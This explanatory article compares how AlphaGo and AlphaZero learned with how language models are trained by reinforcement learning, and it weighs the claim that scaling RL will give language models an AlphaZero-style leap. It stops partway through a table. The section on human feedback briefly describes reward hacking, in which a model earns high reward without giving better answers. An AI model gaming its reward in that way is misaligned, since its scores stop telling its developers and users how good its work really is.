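# Forecasts that scaling reinforcement learning will give language models an AlphaZero-style leap

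## How AlphaZero learned and how language models are trained

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. In late 2017 it beat a champion program at each game without having studied any human games. It learned through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and is updated to make high-reward behavior more likely. From 2024 to 2026, some researchers and laboratory leaders forecast that scaling up RL far enough would likewise take language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, past the best human experts and toward strategies nobody had thought of. Skeptics replied that most tasks lack anything like a game's rules and final score, or that a system built on human text is the wrong place to start.

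Both sides base their arguments on a comparison of two training methods. DeepMind developed one of them over about two years, in a series of Go programs that began with AlphaGo.

### AlphaGo

Go has short rules, no dice and no hidden cards, so a computer could in principle solve it by following every line of play to the end, but there are far too many lines to follow. A player has around 250 moves to choose from and a game lasts around 150 moves, which gives a tree of roughly 10^360 positions, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), written to accompany a reinforcement learning course at Cornell. A Go program therefore has to skip most moves, and stop looking long before the game ends and estimate who is ahead. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to select promising moves and to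 estimate who is ahead.

AlphaGo's first policy learned by imitating human players. A policy is a system's rule for choosing its next action, and it assigns a probability to each option. The training data was about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server, and each update raised the probability of the move the human had played. On positions it had not seen, the policy picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

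Next came self-play, in which a system practices against copies of itself. The team made a copy of the imitation policy and had it play about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions. A win counted +1, a loss −1, and nothing before the end of the game counted at all. The update then raised the probability of every move the policy had made in the games it won, blunders included, and lowered the probability of every move in the games it lost. That is a crude signal for any single move, but over a million games the moves that tend to appear in wins come out ahead. The new policy beat the imitation policy in more than 80% of their games. With no lookahead whatever it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. (An imitation-only network had won 11% against Pachi. Dean gives that figure as AlphaGo's own, but Silver and colleagues attribute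 it to earlier work.)

The third piece was a value network, which estimates from a board position who will win. The team trained it on one position from each of another 30 million self-play games. They had first tried using whole games, but the network memorized them because neighboring positions, which differ by one stone and share the same result, added little new information.

The last piece, tree search, works only while a game is being played. Starting from the current board, AlphaGo runs a large number of simulations, each of which walks down one line of possible moves. At every step the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest sum of two terms. One is $Q$, the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The other is an exploration bonus:

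$$U(a) = c \, P(a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\text{simulations so far}}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is how often the search has already tried it, and $c$ is a constant. Early on, the bonus sends the search to moves that the policy rates as likely. As the counts grow, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mostly on $Q$. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast playout to the end of the game, then uses that number to update $Q$ for each move that led to the position. Finally, it plays the move that the search tried most often.

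The team used the imitation policy for $P$, although the self-play policy was the stronger player. The imitation policy gave better results inside the search. They wrote that this was presumably because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 a version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in Seoul.

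### Move 37

The move that people remember is AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one) on the right-hand side of the board. Observers at first thought it was a mistake, according to MIT Technology Review. The commentators almost unanimously said that no human would have played it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer and went on to lose. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* quotes Lee as saying afterwards, "At no time did I feel that I was leading."

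Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Press accounts made this sound rather mysterious. In *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a reporter in Seoul wrote that the machine "knew" the move would make no sense to people and played it anyway. As Dean explains, this knowledge was one output of the imitation policy, the estimated probability that a strong human would choose that point.

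The formula above shows how a search that relies on this policy can choose a move the policy all but rules out. Silver and colleagues list $c = 5$ for the Fan Hui match. Suppose a move has $P = 0.0001$ and the search has never tried it. After 10,000 simulations its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss and +1 a certain win. After a million simulations the bonus is 0.5, while the bonuses of the heavily explored moves have shrunk to almost nothing. So the search will try the unlikely move if it runs long enough. After that, the policy's probability matters less and less, and if the positions that follow look good, the search spends more simulations on the move. The settings in Seoul may have differed, but the search worked in the same way. Lookahead, using evaluations learned largely from self-play, rated Move 37 as good even though the policy copied from humans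 gave it a very low probability.

"Move 37" has become shorthand for a strong idea that no expert expected. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, interprets it in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) as the sign that AI was ready for real scientific problems. Humans can produce such moves too. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a probability of 1 in 10,000, and it led to AlphaGo's only loss of the match.

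### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo had learned from human games, and its inputs included features its designers had worked out by hand, such as whether a move would succeed in a "ladder", a standard capturing sequence. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used neither human games nor these features. It started from random weights, and its only inputs were the stones on the board and the recent moves. It used one network for both the move probabilities and the value estimate, and no fast playouts.

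With no human moves to copy, the policy needed something else to learn from, and the team gave it the results of its own search. In every position of a self-play game the program ran 1,600 simulations. The share of simulations that went through each move became the target for the policy, and the winner of the game became the target for the value estimate. The quantity that training minimizes is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

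where $z$ is the game's result and $v$ the network's prediction of it, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's shares and $\mathbf{p}$ the network's probabilities. The final term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

Suppose the network gives an opening move a probability of 5%, and 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go through it. The target for that move is then 75%. After the update, the network gives the move a higher probability, so the next search starts from a better guess and finds even better moves. AlphaGo Zero got much more detailed feedback this way than AlphaGo's self-play policy had, with a correction at every position instead of one win or loss for a whole game.

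AlphaGo Zero overtook the Seoul version of AlphaGo after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same algorithm and network design but had started from human games and kept the handcrafted features. The team also trained an identical network only to predict human moves. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was beating it. By then AlphaGo Zero had also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and it later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations.

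A good part of this strength came from searching through possible moves during play. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. The same network without search, playing only its most probable move, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

AlphaZero carried the method over to other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed what was still specific to Go, mainly the use of rotated and mirrored boards, and made room for draws. They then ran the same algorithm with nearly identical settings on all three games, training a separate network for each. The results, over 100 games per match:

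| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training. Google used 5,000 of its specialized AI chips to generate the training games, 44 million of them over the full nine-hour run. But during play, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong.

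AlphaZero was still given one kind of human knowledge, the rules. It used them to work out what position each imagined move would lead to and to score finished games. The rules served as a simulator, a program that reproduces a task exactly and takes little enough computation to allow millions of attempts. One of the main disputes is over how many other tasks have a simulator. A later DeepMind program, MuZero (2020), learned to plan without being given the rules.

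### Pretraining and human feedback

A language model, like AlphaGo, starts with imitation. In pretraining, it learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Paris", the penalty is 1.61 when the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and 0.69 when the probability was 0.5. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to answer a question well.

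In the terms used for AlphaGo, the base model is a policy, the text so far is the position, and the next token is the move.

Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and RL then adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in early 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year. It works well for tone and helpfulness, but the reward is only a prediction of what people will like. With heavy enough training on this reward, the model finds answers that score well without being any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

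### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so there is no need to predict what people would think of it. The program can compare a math answer with a known numerical result, run code against a suite of tests, or check a formal proof line by line. Such a program is called a verifier, and RL on tasks that a verifier can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

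In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a version of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In one update, for example, the model receives a competition problem whose answer is 204. It writes eight complete attempts, or rollouts, which differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to the two attempts that end in 204 and 0 to the other six.

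The average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's score is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which here is 0.433:

- correct attempts: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- wrong attempts: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update then raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these scores. A cap limits how much one batch can change the model. As in AlphaGo's self-play stage, the whole attempt shares a single score, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

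As a toy example, suppose the model has only two methods for solving the problem, a substitution that always works and a brute-force expansion that never does, and it uses the substitution 25% of the time. One update with a small step (0.1, applied directly to the model's preference score for each method) raises that to about 26.7%. After many such updates, the model regularly uses the substitution, and because the same weights handle every problem, this tendency can spread to problems it has not been trained on.

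If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, solved 12%. OpenAI also reported that accuracy kept rising with more RL and, separately, with more test-time compute (computation spent while answering). AlphaGo had also improved with more training and with more computation during play. OpenAI did not publish details of the training method.

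In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, with the model's weights and a paper describing how the company had trained it. The paper also covered a related experimental model, R1-Zero, whose name echoes AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek applied RL directly to R1-Zero's base model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. Simple rules checked the model's answers and their format. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71% during training, and its answers grew longer as it began rechecking its steps. The "Zero" is not quite accurate, since the base model had already been trained on trillions of tokens, many of them written by people. Still, these two releases revived the comparison with AlphaZero.

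| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaZero (2017) | Language model with RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of about 30 million human positions | Random weights | Imitation of trillions of tokens of text |
| Practice | Games against earlier versions of itself | Games against itself | Attempts at set problems, usually with no opponent |
| Reward | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | The verifier's mark |
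| What the policy learns to repeat | Moves from games it won | The moves its search tried most, in every position | Tokens from attempts that beat the group's average |
| Tree search | At play time | In training and at play time | Usually none; the model reasons at length in text |
| Scope of one trained system | Go | One game | Many subjects |

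## What would count as an AlphaZero-style leap

The phrase "AlphaZero-style leap" combines several claims. At its core is a rise above the best human performance that comes from a system's own experience and includes strategies humans had not found. People who make the comparison may also expect the system to keep improving, to do so in many fields, and to produce ideas that humans can use. That gives six criteria, which researchers can check one at a time:

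1. The system performs better than the best humans.
2. Its gains come from its own experience, not from human examples.
3. Some of its strategies are improbable under human practice.
4. It keeps improving with more training.
5. It does this across many tasks.
6. Humans can study its ideas and adopt them.

### Better than the best humans

This is easy to check in Go and chess, because games have winners and players have ratings. A year after Lee Sedol's defeat, AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. Beheim (2025) reports in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of 1,285 points gives the human an expected score of $1/(1+10^{1285/400})$, or about one win in 1,600 games. That is an extrapolation,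 since programs can earn such ratings only by playing other programs.

A system with a high rating can still have weak spots. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* describes research on a Go program that can beat the world's best players but has flaws that a hostile AI can find. People can learn to exploit these flaws and beat the program.

Language models have no opponent and no rating of this kind. One way to measure a leap is to give a model and the best experts the same tasks, with the same time and tools. Exams such as AIME, the olympiad qualifier on which OpenAI tested o1, are too easy for this purpose, because a perfect score would only tie the best students. Another is to use problems that experts have tried and failed to solve. These have no ceiling, but a single success is hard to interpret without knowing how many other problems the model attempted.

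### Gains from the system's own experience

AlphaZero meets the strictest form of this criterion because it learned without any human games. AlphaGo, the program that played Move 37, does not, because it first learned to imitate human players and then improved through self-play.

Like AlphaGo, a language model starts by imitating humans, because it is pretrained on human text. A criterion that excluded such systems would rule out every language model of the present kind. Researchers can instead measure how much a model gains after pretraining by giving it the same problems before and after RL. A gain may only mean that RL made the model use more often a method it already used occasionally. To check for this, researchers give the model from before RL many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

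A system that learns entirely from self-play can still develop concepts that humans already use. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero also came to prefer many of the same opening moves as humans, in roughly the same proportions.

Surprising play doesn't require learning from experience. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on knowledge that people had built into it. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, recount that it astonished grandmasters in the second game by building up a positional advantage and then denying Kasparov any counterplay. Kasparov accused IBM of cheating and maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years.

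### Improbable under human practice

For Move 37 there is a number: the policy that imitated human players gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000. Information theory converts a probability $p$ into surprisal, measured in bits:

$$-\log_2 p = -\log_2(0.0001) \approx 13.3 \text{ bits}$$

Move 37 had a surprisal of about 13 bits, the same as correctly guessing 13 coin flips in a row. A move picked at random from 250 legal ones would have a surprisal of only 8 bits, so the policy gave Move 37 a probability about 40 times lower than random choice would. Many terrible moves would have an equally high surprisal, so surprisal counts as evidence of a leap only when there is separate evidence that the move was good.

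Language models also assign a probability to each token, but adding up the surprisal of every token in a proof doesn't measure how original the proof is. Suppose a routine textbook proof is 500 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.7. Each token then contributes 0.51 bits and the whole proof about 257 bits, nearly 20 times the figure for Move 37. Its probability is around 1 in $10^{77}$, although it contains nothing new. The bits come from small choices of wording, notation and order, so the total grows with length.

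An ordinary game of Go can also have a high total surprisal, because surprisal adds up over the moves. If the imitation policy gave every move of a 150-move game a probability of one half, the total would be 150 bits. The 13.3 bits for Move 37 are the surprisal of that move alone, given the moves before it.

For a proof, the comparable quantity is the probability of the idea, which adds together all the texts that express it:

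$$P(\text{idea}) = \sum_{x \,\text{expresses the idea}} P(x)$$

Researchers could estimate the sum by sampling, since nobody can list all those texts. They would have a model trained only on human writing attempt the problem thousands of times, then ask experts to sort the attempts by approach. If 3 attempts in 10,000 used the idea, its surprisal would be about 11.7 bits. If none did, researchers could be 95% confident that its probability was below roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Showing that an idea is at least as rare as Move 37 would therefore take about 30,000 attempts, none of which used it.

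The weak point is sorting proofs into approaches. If "uses induction" counts as an approach, hardly any proof is surprising, and if every detail counts, every proof is. Board games don't have this problem because the possible moves in a position are already distinct. The choice of model also matters. AlphaGo's imitation policy had learned from strong players, while a base model has learned from mathematical writing by people of all abilities.

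The baseline also needs a date. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites an analysis that replayed 300 years of human Go games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program agreed with the human's move more often over time, and agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such programs became public. If people copy a surprising move, a model trained on later games or papers would rate it as ordinary.

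### Continued improvement and breadth

AlphaGo Zero kept improving after it reached human strength and became much stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The equivalent evidence for a language model is a curve of performance on unseen problems against the amount of RL, with the base model held fixed. A better score from a company's next release is weaker evidence, because the company has usually changed the base model as well. AlphaGo Zero's longest run has a milder version of this problem, because it used a larger network as well as more training.

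Breadth can mean that one algorithm works in many domains, or that training a model in one domain improves it in others. AlphaZero was broad only in the first sense, because its algorithm worked for three games but each trained network could play only one. A language model handles many subjects with one set of weights, so people also expect the second kind of breadth, for example that RL on mathematics will improve its legal reasoning. Researchers can test this by training a model on some subjects and measuring the change in others.

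### Ideas that people adopt

In August 2026, Google DeepMind wrote that Move 37 had inspired experts to explore new strategies and that AlphaZero had inspired "entirely new lines of play in chess". Go is a good place to test such claims because superhuman programs arrived at a known date and professional games are recorded in detail.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, taken from the first 60 moves of games played from 1950 to 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman program, to simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision. Each move's quality score was 100 minus the number of percentage points by which its chance of winning fell below that of the program's choice. If the program's choice would win 55% of the time and the human's move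 52%, the human's move scored 97.

To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50, and one where it came at move 20 scored 40.

Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose after 2016–2017. Players also began to depart from previously recorded games earlier. In a regression that controlled for the player and the move number, the moves that first departed from earlier games improved by about 1.11 points, and all other moves by 0.60. Before the programs arrived, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards they were only about 0.09 points worse.

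Shin and colleagues concluded that the programs may have improved human play by encouraging players to break with tradition. They also tested in several ways whether players had just memorized the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched the program's first choice, but quality still rose when the team left those out. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, where whole positions are almost always new, and for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. The novelty of human moves still increased when the team added 600,000 moves from the program's games against itself to the historical record.

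In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argues that these tests rest on a misunderstanding of how people memorize Go. Chess players learn whole positions, while Go players learn *joseki*, standard sequences for one part of the board, and early in the game those parts barely affect each other. By move 21, 99% of games as a whole are new to the database, but each corner may hold a sequence that both players know by heart. In one of the critic's practice games, the full-board position was new from move 7, yet by move 36 both players had still made only locally memorized moves. Measuring originality by the full board is much the same mistake as judging a proof's originality by its exact words, since known parts can form a new combination.

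The critic also points out that early positions often have more than ten moves of almost equal value. Players know many of the program's other preferred moves, so a move that differs from its first choice may also be memorized. In a 2021 paper, an overlapping group of researchers found that human play improved only up to move 60. Games last around 240 moves, and in the critic's experience most of the important decisions come after move 60.

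The objection to the memorization tests is convincing. The further claim, that players have not improved where it matters, is harder to establish because of a flaw in the quality score, which the critic also describes. Late in a game, one side is often so far ahead that even a poor move barely changes the chance of winning. Real improvement after move 60 could therefore have almost no effect on the score.

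There is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement that did occur. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This doesn't show whether the peers understood the programs' ideas or copied them. Go meets the criterion if people only have to adopt an idea, but the case is much weaker if they must also understand it.

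The change looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The distribution of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change later fell back to its level before AlphaGo. On a map that grouped games by their first 50 moves, no new clusters appeared after 2016, whereas Japanese players of the early 20th century had opened up several new regions. Most of the openings humans had settled on survived, even though Ke Jie said after losing to AlphaGo Master that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Two moves are a coarse measure, though, and the programs' improvements to familiar sequences mostly come later in the game. In chess, Beheim finds no clear disruption from AlphaZero, which is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's account.

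### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An experiment can at least test whether people can apply an idea to positions they have not seen, whereas game records can't show whether players understand an idea or are copying it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's chess network and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

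The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a position. To find concepts AlphaZero had learned late, they collected positions in which two strong versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected and others that it rejected. They then used optimization to look for a vector with few nonzero entries that gave higher scores to positions on the selected line than to positions on the rejected lines.

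Many of the vectors were useless or specific to one position, so the team tested whether another program could learn from them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's example positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They counted a concept as useful only if the student improved faster than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

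The next filter was for novelty. The team fed 17,184 positions through the network and compared the activations from grandmasters' games with those from AlphaZero's own games. In one late layer, the human games spanned 7,857 dimensions and AlphaZero's games 8,269, about 5% more. For each concept vector $v$, the team then measured how well it could rebuild the vector from $k$ basis directions of each set:

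$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error that remains with directions from human games, and the second is the error that remains with directions from AlphaZero's games. A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

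In one example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6.

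Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Together the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 after. All four improved. The largest gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

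Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right, since the study had only four players and no comparison group that practiced without the solutions. They acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, although world champions do that routinely. The novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with a sample of grandmaster games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a concept could pass even if some chess book explains it. The grandmasters did describe some of the ideas as "something new" and "not natural", which is some evidence that those ideas were novel.

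Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model by comparing its activations on its own proofs with those on human proofs, teaching the differences to mathematicians, and testing the mathematicians on new problems. A simpler approach is to look for human concepts in each layer of the model. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* with a grandmaster-level chess transformer, the same type of network as most language models. They detected concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent unfamiliar ideas, or they may store familiar ones in a form the test misses.

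### A new move or a new game

Demis Hassabis makes a distinction that none of the six criteria captures. In an essay that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, he called Move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential, but wrote that true invention would require a system to invent a game as deep as Go, rather than find a new strategy within Go. In an interview that CMSWire published, he made the same distinction in mathematics, between solving a conjecture and coming up with a breakthrough conjecture. By that standard, the proofs of old conjectures that AI systems found in 2026 would not count as true invention, however good they are.

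Hassabis returned to the subject in a June 2026 conversation with Semafor, this time using an example from physics. True creativity, on this account, means forming a new concept that does more than extrapolate from what humans know. To pass what Hassabis calls the Einstein test, a model would have to rediscover relativity given only the evidence Einstein had. The article's answer to whether today's models could do this is "Probably not."

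AlphaZero received the rules and the definition of winning, and searched for good moves within them. A system that invents a game has to choose the rules, with no final score to measure how good they are. Self-play could help a little, for instance by revealing that the first player always wins or that extra skill soon stops mattering, but it could not reveal whether people would still enjoy the game after a thousand years. The Einstein test has a clearer answer but is hard to run on current models, which were all trained on text about relativity. Researchers would need a model trained only on text from before the discovery. There is far less of that text, so a failure might reflect too little data instead of too little creativity.

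AlphaZero would fail both tests, so someone who accepts Hassabis's standard can agree that language models have made an AlphaZero-style leap and still deny that they are truly creative.

### How the criteria come apart

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero each satisfy a different set of the six criteria:

| | Deep Blue (1997) | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaZero (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the best humans | Beat the world champion | Yes | Yes |
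| Gains from own experience | No, built on human knowledge | In part, after imitating humans | Yes |
| Improbable strategies | Astonished grandmasters, but without a measured probability | Yes, Move 37 | Some, alongside many familiar openings |
| Improves with more training | Not how it gained its strength | Yes | Yes |
| Breadth | Chess | Go | Three games, with a separate network for each |
| Ideas humans adopt | Human play improved afterwards | Changes within familiar openings | Four grandmasters learned some; little visible effect on chess as a whole |

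Suppose a language model, after a long run of RL, proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for 50 years. The proof combines known techniques in an order nobody had tried. Mathematicians understand it and start using one of its steps in their own work. The same training has not improved the model's legal reasoning.

One observer calls this a leap because the model did what the best humans could not and RL made the difference. A second disagrees because the model learned every technique from human text and improved only in mathematics. They may agree on every fact about the model and the proof, and differ only over whether a leap must be broad and start without human knowledge. If the second observer also believes that the base model would have found the proof in 10,000 attempts, they also disagree about a fact, which an experiment could check.

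## Silver and Sutton's case for an era of experience

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a short April 2025 paper written as a chapter for an MIT Press book, they argue that AI can surpass humans in many important fields only if it learns mainly from its own experience. Their forecast extends well beyond mathematics and code. They expect AI agents, systems that act over many steps to reach a goal, to learn from the real world much as AlphaZero learned from games.

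### Why human data is not enough

Language models have learned to write poems, solve physics problems and summarize legal documents by imitating people. But only some data can still improve a model that is already strong. Silver and Sutton write that developers have used up most of this data in mathematics, coding and science, or soon will. They add that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they cite no measurements.

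Even an unlimited supply of human text would lack the theorems and technologies nobody has thought of yet. Silver and Sutton conclude that imitation alone probably cannot reach superhuman ability across many important subjects. They were right to hedge, because a model that imitates many people can outperform each of them. Suppose three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 64.8% of the time, so a model that learns from all three and gives the most common answer is more accurate than any of them. But this kind of gain doesn't produce new strategies like Move 37, which a vote among strong Go players would never have chosen.

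Training on human feedback (RLHF) lets a model go beyond imitation, because people can reward an answer that nobody has written before. But people still decide which answers are good, usually before anyone has tried them, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgment. When an expert rates health advice or a proposed experiment by reading it, the model never learns a strategy that the expert underrates. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning games. If commentators had scored its moves one by one instead, Move 37 would have scored badly.

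Silver and Sutton describe the resulting ceiling as usually "impenetrable", which seems too strong. People can often recognize a good solution that they could not have found, such as the answer to a puzzle. A model can therefore improve beyond its judges' ability, until they can no longer tell better answers from worse ones.

If human examples and human ratings both run out, the remaining source of data is the agent's own interaction with its environment. Silver and Sutton add that this data must improve as the agent does. A fixed program for generating practice problems isn't enough, because a strong agent soon outgrows the problems. Self-play meets the requirement because AlphaZero's opponent was always about as good as AlphaZero. Their main recent example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof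 checker.

### Four features of the new agents

Silver and Sutton expect these agents, unlike chatbots, to learn from long streams of experience, act directly in the world, receive rewards based on what happens there, and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

A conversation with a chatbot is usually short, and little or nothing carries over to the next one. An agent with a continuous stream of experience could keep adapting for years. A health agent might track a user's sleep and activity through a wearable for many months, and a tutor might change its methods as a student's Spanish improves. An agent with a long stream can also accept a loss now for a gain later, as AlphaZero did when it used an extra bishop move to weaken Black's king.

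Chatbots mostly exchange text with a user. By early 2025, some models could also run code and operate a computer through the same interface people use. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to control telescopes and laboratory robots. Such agents can observe the results of their actions, including actions that no person would have tried.

Those results can supply the reward. A grounded reward, in Silver and Sutton's sense, measures the consequences of an action in the world instead of a person's advance judgment of it. A language tutor's reward could be the student's exam results, and a materials agent's could be the tensile strength that a simulator calculates for its design. People can provide grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted instead of rating the recipe in advance. Silver and Sutton think such signals are plentiful and list dozens, including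 profit, energy consumption, "likes" and pain.

Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for computation, so a system that learns how to think from experience may find a better one. They also warn that a model that learns to reason from people can inherit their mistakes. One that had learned from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that agents must do the same.

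One way to do this is with a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, a health agent could predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. It would then compare its prediction with later measurements and correct the model. AlphaZero didn't need to learn such a model because it was given the rules of the game.

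### The two-level reward

An agent that pursues one fixed signal, such as profit, would make a poor general assistant because users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a two-level reward. At the lower level, the agent maximizes a combination of measured signals. At the upper level, the system uses the user's feedback to change that combination.

In their example, a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", and the reward becomes a function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. They suggest that a neural network could compute this function. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

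$$r = w_1 \times \text{heart rate} + w_2 \times \text{sleep} + w_3 \times \text{steps}$$

An example with invented numbers shows how the levels interact. Each signal is scaled so that 0 is the user's present level and 1 is a large improvement, which for resting heart rate means a lower rate. The weights start at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the agent is choosing between two exercise plans.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward with first weights | Reward with new weights |
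|---|---|---|---|---|---|
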